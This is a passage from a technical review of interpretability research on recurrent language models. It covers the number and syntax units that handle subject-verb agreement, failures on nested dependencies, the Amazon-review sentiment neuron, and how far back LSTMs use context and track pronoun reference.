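The network still handled the easy sentences after losing either unit, so information about number had to be available elsewhere as well. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model on every cell except units 776 and 988 to decode the subject's number when the subject appeared. They then tested it on later words in sentences with an attractor, scoring it by AUC, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the answers are always reversed.

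The model performed well for several words, but its performance fell to about 0 around the second noun, the attractor. This means that the remaining cells switched to the attractor's number rather than losing the number signal. Models trained on either of the two number units alone still worked after the attractor.

The researchers identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Each predicted the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9 while the network read the subject, then switched at the next noun. Removing all ten harmed performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units.

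The network thus encodes number in two ways. Over a short distance, many units carry it redundantly, and a linear model can decode it. Over a longer distance with an attractor, it depends on two units. This would explain why the probe that Giulianelli and colleagues trained at the subject transferred so badly to later words. At the subject, the probe could rely on short-range units, whose activations then changed with the next noun.

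The two studies are harder to reconcile on the source of the errors. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units almost always encoded the right number even when the network got the verb wrong, though they describe this observation as qualitative and give no error count. They suspect interference from the short-range units. Giulianelli and colleagues found the number signal already weak at the subject and reversed after the attractor. Their sentences came from Wikipedia, whereas Lakretz and colleagues used templates with a small, common vocabulary, so the two groups may have studied different kinds of error.

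### A unit that tracks the open dependency

The gates of the number units need a signal that marks when to store a number and when to release it. A visible character can provide that signal for the quotation unit, but for agreement the signal has to distinguish the subject from other nouns and the main verb from other verbs.

Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal by decoding syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In their example, "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Later words tend to be deeper, so a model could estimate depth from position alone. They therefore selected 4,033 words such that every combination of position (7 to 12) and depth (3 to 8) was equally common. A linear regression on all the hidden units accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in depth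 (R² = 0.85).

The states of untrained networks also predict depth well, perhaps because they reflect length. The balanced sample partly answers the objection this raises. Lakretz and colleagues do not report the same regression on an untrained copy of their network, which would have been a more complete control.

A small set of units had unusually large weights in the regression, and the researchers called them syntax units. Removing the whole set reduced accuracy on sentences with attractors more than removing random sets of the same size. The difference was clear for singular subjects in the "boy near the cars" sentences (p below 0.001) and borderline for plural ones (p = 0.052).

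The activity of one of these units, number 1150, rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply afterwards. This happened in sentences with adverbs, with a prepositional phrase, with a relative clause that contained its own verb, and with two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs. So although depth helped to find the unit, its activity looks more like a signal that the main verb is still to come than a count of open phrases.

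Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the number units. Lakretz and colleagues scaled each weight by how active its sending unit becomes, then compared all the weights leading into each gate. The weights from 1150 to the forget gates of 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean, and those to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1, so the stored number is kept, and the input gates towards 0, so no other noun can overwrite it. When 1150 turns negative after the verb, both effects reverse and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

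The account is coherent, but the evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the two number units, 776 and 988. It consists mainly of the unit's activity and weights. When every unit was removed in turn, only 776 and 988 stood out, and the later ablation removed the syntax units as a group. A more direct test would set 1150 to a negative value in the middle of "the boys near the car" and check whether unit 776 then loses the number of "boys". The other syntax units had no readable pattern and no clear connection to the number units, so their contribution is unclear. A single readable unit tracks the relation between the main subject and its verb, while information about depth is spread over many units.

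The 2019 paper gives evidence that other networks develop the same circuit only in a footnote. According to the footnote, the key findings held for the same model with different random starting weights and training settings, but no figures are given. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) give figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied a network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia, and 19 copies that they trained themselves from different starting weights.

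In Italian, removing a single unit never reduced any of the 20 networks to chance accuracy. In the original network, removing the most important unit, number 815, reduced accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects with a plural attractor. Removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy for plural subjects to chance, and every network reached chance before losing four. Removing more units reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, because the networks then defaulted to the singular.

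In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit's gates followed the pattern found in English. Seven of these networks used a single unit for both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. Gender agreement between a noun and a later adjective worked similarly. Removing three units reduced average accuracy to 56 and 52 per cent in the two conditions with an attractor. Training therefore reliably produces a small set of number units, but it does not reliably divide them into one singular and one plural unit. Lakretz and colleagues did not look for syntax units in Italian, so the replication does not extend to unit 1150.

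### One agreement inside another

The circuit implies that the network should have trouble with the inner verb in sentences like "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The outer verb, "are", agrees with "keys", and the inner verb, "holds", agrees with "man". When the network reaches "man", the number units are already storing the number of "keys", and their input gates are shut. The short-range units can take in "man", but they switch to "cabinets" three words later. By the time the network has to predict "holds", both sets of units indicate a plural, and no known part of the circuit still stores the singular number of "man".

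The network should therefore do worse than chance on the inner verb, even though the inner subject is much closer to its verb than the outer subject. If "near the cabinets" is left out, the short-range units should still hold the number of "man", so the network may get the verb right. If one agreement ends before the other begins, the number units can handle both.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested these predictions on the Italian network, with 4,096 sentences for each structure. The results in the table are for the inner or second verb.

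| Structure | Example, in English | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | the son says that the boy loves | good | almost no errors |
| Successive, long | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | almost no errors |
| Nested, short | the son that the boy observes avoids | none | many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor | worse than chance |

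The last two results are for sentences whose two subjects differ in number. In the long nested sentences, the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb throughout. The activity of unit 815 was consistent with these results. In successive sentences, it returned to zero after the first verb and then encoded the second subject's number. In nested sentences, it kept the outer subject's number until the outer verb.

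This study is one of the few in this literature to use a description of a network's units to predict a failure before testing for it. The researchers then asked whether people fail in the same way. They showed 61 Italian speakers sentences word by word, some with a verb of the wrong number, and counted the wrong verbs that the speakers missed. People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But lengthening the inner dependency did not add significantly to the effect of the subjects differing in number, and even on the hardest sentences people performed slightly better than chance (p = 0.028). *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects* likewise finds only a partial match between networks and people.

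Transformers fail in a similar way, so the failure is less specific to the circuit than it first appears. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested English versions of the nested sentences on four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's transformer, and on the English LSTM that contains units 776 and 988. On short nested sentences, the largest GPT-2 made almost no errors. Adding a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinets" made all four transformers fall below chance on the inner verb when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The LSTM fell below chance in this case and also when the inner subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular.

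GPT-2 has no gates or recurrent state, so a shut gate cannot have caused its failure. The same error can evidently arise in other ways, so observing it in an LSTM only moderately supports the number-unit explanation. The outer subject and the noun next to the verb also had the same number, so the results don't show which noun misled the models. The English LSTM departed from the Italian pattern by doing worse on the outer verb than on the inner one in short nested sentences, with error rates above 20 per cent, although the number units should protect the outer dependency.

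A second weakness is the step from "few units" to "only one number at a time". A single unit can in principle hold several values at different scales, as the one-unit stack for brackets does. *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar in a trained network. The study used an artificial language in which a series of nouns is followed by the matching verbs in reverse order, with meaningless filler words in between. This amounts to matching two types of bracket, singular and plural. Six kinds of recurrent network, including two with a built-in stack, were trained on nine versions of the language with different amounts of nesting and filler.

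In the LSTM trained on the deepest and longest sentences, removing unit 23 reduced accuracy to near chance (below 55 per cent) on several verbs with singular subjects, including the middle and outer verbs in sentences with three nested agreements. Accuracy on the innermost verb held up whichever single unit was removed, which suggests that several units represent the most recent noun, as in the English network. Lakretz and colleagues then plotted the average activity of unit 23 in sentences with two filler words in each gap. Just before each verb, the unit's activity showed whether that verb's subject was singular or plural. The network's whole state also retained the earlier nouns as smaller differences in activity, a pattern they call a "fractal-like" code.

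So one unit carried information about three subjects, which means that having few units does not by itself prevent nesting. The circuit from the Wikipedia network cannot handle nesting because its gates stay shut until the outer verb arrives. The code in unit 23 was also fragile. When the researchers put 12 filler words in each gap instead of two, it no longer clearly separated singular from plural outer subjects, even with only two nested agreements.

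Training on nested sentences did not produce a general rule either. All six kinds of network generalized to longer gaps than those in training, and one LSTM trained on gaps of up to 16 words handled gaps of 32 when there was only one agreement. None generalized systematically to deeper nesting, including those with a stack, although the stack-LSTM was perfect on almost all combinations within its training range. On sentences that were nested too deeply, the LSTMs tended to get the innermost verbs right, and sometimes the outermost one, but not those in the middle.

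### Could simpler rules explain the success?

Several researchers have argued that networks do well on agreement because rules of thumb work for most sentences. Kuncoro and colleagues suggest that LSTMs are biased towards recent nouns, since errors increase with each attractor. To test this, they trained an LSTM on characters, which puts subject and verb many more steps apart. Without attractors, it did as well as the best word-based model (1.2 against 1.3 per cent errors), but with four attractors it made twice as many errors (27.8 against 13.8 per cent). The character model also has to work out what the words are, so the added distance may not be the only cause of the extra errors.

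Their better evidence comes from a network that combines the words of each finished phrase into a single vector, so that "the boys near the car" becomes one item directly before the verb. According to Jia, the network's error rate with four attractors was 9.4 per cent. An LSTM that received the same parse trees as extra symbols in its input did no better than an ordinary LSTM. The gain therefore came from building the phrases into the network's computation, not just from marking where they begin and end.

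The ten short-range units implement a bias towards recent nouns, but they cannot explain the network's success on sentences with attractors. A rule that made the verb agree with the last noun would score zero on sentences like "the boys near the car greet", whereas the intact network scored 92.0 per cent.

Another possible rule is to make the verb agree with the first noun of the sentence. In their 2019 paper, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this kind of suggestion to Linzen and Leonard and to a conference poster by Kuncoro and others. Accuracy on the templates cannot rule it out, because every template begins with the subject, so the rule would score 100 per cent. The activity of the units is more informative. Unit 815 in the Italian network switches from the first subject to the second after the first subject's verb, so it does not simply store the first noun. Unit 1150 in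 the English network stays active past the verb of a relative clause, so it does not simply stay active until the next verb.

But in a long nested sentence, the Italian network matches the inner verb to the outer subject, as the first-noun rule predicts. The circuit is therefore more capable than the first-noun rule but less capable than a full grammar. It has one place to store a subject and a signal that distinguishes the main verb from an embedded one.

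Linzen and Leonard found that networks had learned a different kind of rule, that relative clauses are usually short. They trained LSTMs with 50 or 1,000 units to predict verb number directly, then compared their errors with those of people. When the attractor was in a relative clause, as in "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers", the small networks made errors 30 per cent of the time and the large ones 24 per cent. Both did far better when it was in a prepositional phrase, as in "the demo tape from the popular rock singers". People showed a slight tendency to do better with relative clauses.

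The researchers then varied the length of the clause, from "the lion that the tigers ate" to "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". As the clause grew longer, the networks made fewer errors on the verb after it, as though they were already treating the clause as finished. They made more errors on the verb inside the clause, increasingly matching it to "lion" even though "tigers" came immediately before it. Reversing the order of two phrases had a similar effect. "The bird near the trees that eats the worms", with the relative clause next to the main verb, produced more than twice as many errors as the version with the clause first.

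These networks had learned to estimate where a clause ends rather than detect it. The network with unit 1150 may not do the same, since it learned to predict words and not just verb number. Its flag stayed up through some exceptionally long dependencies, which is evidence against a simple length limit. But Lakretz and colleagues did not lengthen one type of clause step by step, so they could have missed a gradual decline.

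Good performance on a few templates is also weak evidence of grammatical ability in general. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested an LSTM language model on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The pairs covered agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "any" that need a negative context. The model did poorly on many of the constructions. Extra training on syntactic labels helped, but the model remained far less accurate than people.

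The most useful further test of the circuit would put a noun before the subject, as in "near the cars the boy greets the guy". If the number units store the number of "cars", they follow the first noun. If they store the number of "boy", something in the network identifies the subject by its grammatical role, and the next step would be to find out whether unit 1150 provides that information or only receives it.

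## The sentiment of a whole review

Unlike a subject's number, which matters when the verb arrives, a reviewer's opinion affects the choice of words throughout a review. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported that a recurrent language model stored this opinion almost entirely in one unit. They had trained the model for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels, to predict the next byte (nearly always the next character in English text).

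The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. Before computing the gates, it combines the previous hidden state with the current byte:

$$m_t = (W_{mx} x_t) \odot (W_{mh} h_{t-1})$$

The vector $m_t$ then replaces $h_{t-1}$ in the LSTM equations, so each byte can change how the previous hidden state affects the new one. The cell state still updates coordinate by coordinate, as in an ordinary LSTM.

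### From 4,096 units to one

To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and recorded the final cell state of each, squashed by tanh. They then trained a logistic regression on these vectors, choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_n (w \cdot c_n + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $c_n$ is the vector for review $n$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The second sum is called an L1 penalty. It grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a unit that improves the fit by less than that rate gets a weight of exactly zero.

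OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the regression used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, a threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

The unit also helps explain why the classifier needed so few labels. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier matched a convolutional network trained on 6,920 labelled examples after training on 11. If one unit already separates praise from complaint, the regression only has to find it and set a threshold.

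Other training runs produced similar units. An expanded version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), describes a second network whose best unit scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) describes a separately trained copy that also had one strongly predictive unit, with negative values for positive sentiment. The sign is arbitrary because the weights applied to the unit's output can reverse it. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) reports 93.8 per cent on the Treebank with 8,192 units, but gives results only for all units together.

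### Setting the unit by hand

Radford and colleagues then used the network to write reviews, with the sentiment unit's hidden value fixed at 1 or −1 at every step. They print five samples for each setting. Those generated with the unit at 1 include a recommendation for a pair of trousers and praise for a hammock, while those generated at −1 include complaints about a blank package and a broken product. The control was imperfect, since three of the five negative samples begin with praise, such as "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

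When the experimenters changed the value of this one unit, the sentiment of the text changed too. A probe could not have shown this effect, because it only reads the network's state. The result is evidence that setting the unit is sufficient to shift the sentiment, but not that the unit is necessary, because the network may have other ways to carry sentiment from one sentence to the next.

Two features of the experiment probably make the unit look more powerful than it is in normal use. The hidden value is $o \odot \tanh(c)$, which can approach 1 or −1 but never reach it, so the network was running with a more extreme value than it could produce. The network also receives its own output as input. Once it has generated "love", its other units can respond to that word, so a small push at each step can build up over a review.

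Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, measured the effect on many more samples. They gave a multiplicative LSTM 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and had it generate 20 new reviews from each review. They then used a separate classifier, about 96 per cent accurate on real reviews, to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. On Amazon, fixing the sentiment unit raised the share of new reviews that matched from 63.2 to 70.7 per cent. On Yelp, the share was 71.0 per cent without fixing the unit and 70.1 per cent with it, a difference within the margin of error.

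Even with the unit fixed, about three in ten reviews had the wrong sentiment, so the effect is much weaker than the printed samples suggest. The comparison may understate the unit's influence, because the original review should already have moved the unit in the right direction. A better test would set the unit to 1 and to −1 after the same opening text and count how often the continuations differ in sentiment.

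### What remains without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest tested how much a classifier depends on the sentiment unit. They used the original network's weights and trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent. All the datasets except IMDB consist of short texts.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
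|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. On the Treebank, accuracy rose slightly, by about two sentences in the test set. This is better read as no change, though Donnelly and Roegiest take it as a sign that the unit hindered the classifier.

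The unit alone also did less well on short texts than on IMDB, the benchmark Radford and colleagues used for their comparison. On the single sentences of the Treebank, a classifier with only this unit made about 40 per cent more errors than one with all the units. The claim that one unit holds almost all the sentiment information is therefore much more accurate for long film reviews than for single sentences.

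Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 units chosen at random. Most outperformed the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4 per cent chance of including that unit, so other units must hold much of the sentiment information.

The other units could each be weak sentiment detectors and still classify well together. Suppose a unit's values for positive and negative sentences form two bell curves, with a gap of 2.4 standard deviations between their centres. A threshold halfway between them classifies 88.5 per cent of sentences correctly, which is about what the sentiment unit achieved. If 100 independent units each have a gap $d$, their best weighted sum has a gap of $\sqrt{100}\,d = 10d$. To match the gap of 2.4, each unit needs a gap of only 0.24, which gives it an accuracy of 55 per cent by itself. Real units are not independent, so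 each would need to be somewhat more accurate than that.

The two papers are therefore compatible. The network encodes sentiment compactly in one unit and redundantly across the rest. Subject–verb agreement shows a similar redundancy, with many units carrying the subject's number over short distances.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs only after the network had processed the text with the unit in place. At every step, the unit's value had fed into the gates and candidates of the other units, so they could have picked up some of their information about sentiment from it. None of these studies set the unit to zero while the network was running and measured how much worse it predicted the next byte. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* reports that kind of test for the number units, and it brought agreement accuracy close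 to chance in the hardest sentences. The evidence that a network needs the unit is therefore better for the number units, although the demonstration of control is more striking for the sentiment unit.

### The end of the review counts most

Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, so "the sentiment of the review" is also a loose description of what it tracks. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. So the unit responds to the end of a sentence as well as to emotional words.

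Donnelly and Roegiest showed how much the last words matter by adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test text. On the Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, little better than guessing. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words reduced it to 50.30 per cent. When the classifier instead received each unit's average over the whole text, accuracy with the same additions was 89.13 per cent on the Treebank and 89.73 per cent on IMDB.

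These tests used the whole final state, so they do not isolate the sentiment unit. They fit the original paper's results on Yelp, where the classifier with all units was slightly less accurate (95.22 per cent) than a linear classifier based on short word sequences (95.64 per cent). Radford and colleagues think this is partly because their network gives most weight to the last few sentences. A byte-level model has to retain information about sentiment through hundreds of updates from one paragraph to the next.

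### Why one unit?

Radford and colleagues leave this question open but offer two suggestions. The first is that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review, because it affects which adjective follows "the quality is", whether the next sentence starts with "Unfortunately", and whether the writer recommends the product. The second is that the LSTM's gates act on each coordinate separately, which favours single units.

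Matrix multiplication has no preferred coordinates, so if a network used nothing else, one could rotate its state and adjust the weights to compensate. The predictions would stay the same, but every feature would be spread differently over the units. The gates break this symmetry, which gives single units a special role.

A recurrent network also needs only one dimension to track the sentiment of a review. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams et al., 2019) studied four kinds of recurrent network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. It searched for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives no input. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 such points lay roughly along one line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the network's state towards one end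 of the line and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The other networks behaved similarly.

Near a fixed point, a push along the line shrinks by a constant factor at each step, leaving a fraction $e^{-k/\tau}$ after $k$ words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a time constant $\tau$ of about 1,000 words for the slowest direction and about 100 for the next two. After 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review, about 84 per cent of a push along the slowest direction would remain, compared with about 17 per cent along the other two. Only a few directions could carry an opinion from the start of a review to its end.

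However, the line was a direction in the state, and the activity of individual units seemed impossible to interpret. These LSTMs had the same kind of gates, so gates alone do not explain the sentiment unit. The training task may explain the difference. A network trained only to classify sentiment can use all its units to represent it. A language model must also track spelling, grammar and subject matter, which change at different speeds, so keeping sentiment separate is more useful. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

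The training data also matter. Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, found no sentiment unit in LSTMs trained on 200,000 Amazon reviews, but results improved with 2 million and 20 million. In a preliminary run on emails, the best unit detected spam with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for all units together. Spam, like sentiment, is a property of the whole document. For the mood of song lyrics, the figures were 61 and 62 per cent, so the network had learned little about mood, either in a single unit or across all of them.

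*Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (Ferreira and Whitehead, 2019) applied the method of Radford and colleagues to piano music from video games. The L1 regression kept 161 of the 4,096 units, and Ferreira and Whitehead needed a genetic algorithm to find settings that steered the music. The number of units kept depends on the strength of the penalty, and they had only 728 unlabelled pieces, which they expanded by changing key and tempo. Even so, the same architecture and a feature with two values were not enough to produce a single unit that controlled sentiment.

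Newer language models also have usable sentiment directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) fitted a direction in a small model's activations to sentiment labels. Shifting the activations along it by 5 per cent of their length changed the model's sentiment margin by 1.185, while the largest average change from any of 50 random directions was 0.219. This is evidence for a simple pattern, though not for a single unit.

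### Why discourse is different

Sentiment is a property of a whole document, and a network can roughly estimate it by adding up a contribution from each word. A discourse relation holds between parts of a text, as when one sentence gives the reason for another, contrasts with it or gives an example of it. "I returned the jacket because the zip broke" and "The zip broke because I returned the jacket" use the same words and are both negative, but cause and effect have changed places, so a sum over the words cannot distinguish them.

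A simple sum cannot handle even negation, because "not" changes the contribution of the words after it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "not" reverses the next four words and "extremely" strengthens only the next one. The running total again lay along a line, but the effects of the two modifiers were associated with other patterns of activity that died away, so the network needed more than one dimension. This is an easy case, because the modifier always comes before the words it affects and always affects the same number of them.

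*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises earlier work in which networks that sort texts into $N$ categories generally accumulate evidence in $N - 1$ dimensions, so separating positive from negative takes one. But a text with several discourse relations does not belong to one category. Suppose a review has ten sentences, and each sentence after the first relates to one earlier sentence in one of four ways. There are $9! \times 4^9$ possible structures, or about 95 billion. A language model must store enough of the earlier sentences to relate the next one to them, though it can discard the many links that no longer affect the next word.

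A single unit could still help by signalling that a contrast is due. After "Although it was raining", it might stay on until the main clause, much as unit 1150 stays on until the main verb. The rest of the state would have to supply the content of the contrast. Fixing the unit's value for a whole text, as Radford and colleagues did with sentiment, would make little sense, because a contrast is between two particular things.

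A better test would be to run a network on "Although it was raining, he" and replace the suspected part of the state with its value from "Because it was raining, he". If that part represents only the relation between the clauses, the network should become more likely to continue with "took his umbrella" than "left his umbrella at home", while still treating the rain as a fact.

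## Reference and coherence across sentences

In the passage "Ruth lent Clara her van because the trains had stopped. The van broke down, but she still reached Leeds by midnight. Leeds lies on the River Aire.", the word "she" refers to Clara. "Clara" is its antecedent, the earlier mention that a pronoun refers back to. All the mentions of one person or thing form a coreference chain, such as "Ruth" and "her". Once introduced, Ruth, Clara and the van are entities in play, which the text can mention again without reintroducing them. "Because" marks a discourse relation of cause and "but" marks one of contrast, though writers often leave such relations unmarked. The last sentence starts a new topic, the geography of Leeds.

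Unlike sentiment, these features connect particular parts of a text, and representing them requires more information than representing agreement. Ruth and Clara are both singular and female, so a network that stored only number and gender could not identify which of them reached Leeds.

### How far back an LSTM looks

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much earlier text an LSTM language model uses. They trained networks with three layers of 1,150 units on *Wall Street Journal* articles and on Wikipedia. At test time they altered the earlier text and recorded the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives the correct word. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

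Removing all context more than about 150 words back raised perplexity by only 1 per cent on the newspaper text. On Wikipedia, removing context more than about 250 words back had the same effect. The networks therefore used roughly seven to ten sentences of context.

The networks used word order only in the most recent part of that text. When Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled the words within a 20-word window, predictions got worse if the window covered the last 20 words, but hardly changed if it was further back. When they shuffled all the words before a certain point, the order stopped mattering once that point was 50 words back. Replacing those distant words with unrelated text still made predictions worse, so the predictions depended on which words had occurred there but not on their order. A running total like the one for sentiment could hold this kind of information.

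Another test separated memory for the general topic from memory for particular words. When a word had last occurred more than 50 words back, removing all the distant text raised perplexity by 12 per cent, while removing only the word's earlier occurrences raised it by 2 per cent. When the word had occurred within the last 50 words, removing the distant text raised perplexity by about 3.5 per cent, and removing the earlier occurrences raised it by almost 9 per cent. The networks apparently could reuse specific words from the last two or three sentences but retained only rough information about the topic of earlier text.

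These figures are averages over all words, and most words depend little on discourse. The networks needed only the last ten words of context to predict determiners such as "the", but more than 200 to predict infrequent words. A pronoun whose antecedent is 80 words back has almost no effect on the average. The tests also measure only the information the networks use for prediction, so the state could contain more about distant sentences.

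Karpathy and colleagues noticed a related failure in their character-level LSTM. Their example is "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him." If the network mispredicted the letters of the first "Mary", it almost always mispredicted the second in nearly the same way, although the first mention should have made the second much easier to predict.

To measure how much this mattered, they counted an error whenever the network gave the correct next character a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on *War and Peace*. They then removed the errors that hypothetical helpers, called oracles, could have prevented. The first oracle used only the last few characters and removed 18 per cent of the errors. The second removed errors after the first letter of any word that had appeared in the recent text, which made up another 6 per cent, or about 8,400 errors. This figure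 covers all repeated words, not just names.

Making the network larger hardly changed the number of errors on repeated words. The best LSTM had 26 times as many parameters as a smaller one and made about 44,000 fewer errors, but 36,000 of the errors it eliminated could have been avoided using only the last few characters.

The word-level networks of Khandelwal and colleagues did better at reusing recent words, probably because they only had to raise the score of one vocabulary item, while a character-level network has to spell the name again. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) ran a controlled test of this kind of reuse by putting the same list of nouns into a text twice. It found that an LSTM and transformers retrieve earlier words differently, even though the LSTM had more parameters.

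### Finding a pronoun's antecedent

A network could lose information about how a name is spelled and still represent which person it refers to. Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) tested this in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, using a probe on an LSTM and on TransformerXL, a transformer trained on the same Wikipedia text. Their data came from OntoNotes, a collection of documents annotated for coreference. For each pronoun, the probe had to identify an antecedent in the previous 60 words.

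The probe transforms the last-layer state at each earlier word, $h_i$, and the state at the pronoun, $h_t$, in the same way. It then compares them:

$$o_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_i + b) \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_t)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j \cdot o_t)}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $p_i$ is the probability that word $i$ is an antecedent. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are simple rules that use neither network.

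| Method | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest annotated mention | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Choose the nearest identical pronoun | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Choose the most similar state, without training | 41.7 | 48.5 |
| Trained probe | 64.8 | 75.9 |

The LSTM probe beat the rule of matching "she" with the last "she" by only 3.5 points, while the transformer probe beat it by 14.6 points. The transformer was also larger, with 151 million parameters to the LSTM's 126 million, but this difference is small compared with the gap in accuracy.

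The probe relied on number agreement for many of its links. For the LSTM, 98 per cent of the nouns it linked to singular pronouns were singular, and 65 per cent of those it linked to plural pronouns were plural. Some of the mismatches were correct, because a plural pronoun such as "them" can refer to a singular noun such as "the audience".

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that an LSTM tracks reference. The probe uses the state after the network has read the pronoun, so "she" itself supplies the gender and number, and the probe only has to match them to an earlier state. A better test uses windows in which another pronoun refers to someone else.

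| Competing pronoun in the window | LSTM | Transformer | Random choice among pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 81.8 | 100 |
| At least one | 61.3 | 73.8 | 32.0 |
| One of the same number | 55.7 | 65.3 | 26.6 |
| One of the same gender | 40.9 | 48.6 | 15.7 |
| The identical pronoun | 39.7 | 49.1 | 20.3 |

When a passage referred to two different people as "he", the LSTM probe identified the correct antecedent about 40 per cent of the time. This was better than random choice, which Sorodoc and colleagues take as a sign that the networks distinguish entities to some extent. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because antecedents tend to be close and the LSTM's states strongly favour nearby words.

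Their second experiment controlled for distance. They trained a linear map on pairs of pronouns from anywhere in a document, so that two pronouns would have similar vectors only if they referred to the same entity. They then compared pairs of identical pronouns that were equally far apart. The vectors were more similar if the pronouns referred to the same entity, but the difference was much smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer.

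Similarity also fell so fast with distance that two nearby mentions of different people were more alike than two distant mentions of the same person. If the LSTM gave each person a fixed linear code that lasted through the document, a linear map should have been able to isolate it and keep that person's mentions similar. The states contain some information about which person is mentioned, but no lasting code for each person.

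### Changing the pronoun with a few units

In "The father likes the woman, because", both "he" and "she" are acceptable, so the choice of pronoun does not reveal which person the network has used to make it. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, therefore traced each prediction to its sources. They used the Wikipedia LSTM that contains the number units 776 and 988. At every step, they split the hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from a chosen phrase and a part $\gamma_t$ that comes from everything else. The scores for the next word then split in the same way:

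$$W h_t + b = W\beta_t + W\gamma_t + b$$

Female nouns contributed more to "she" and male nouns more to "he", so the network used information about people mentioned earlier. It also defaulted strongly to "he". The constant in $b$ was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which makes "he" about five times as probable, all else being equal. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the network preferred "he" for nouns such as "king" and "bride" and for job titles that people associate with men or women.

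| Subject | Object | Gendered nouns | Job titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | male | 100 | 100 |
| male | female | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| female | male | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| female | female | 1.2 | 84.6 |

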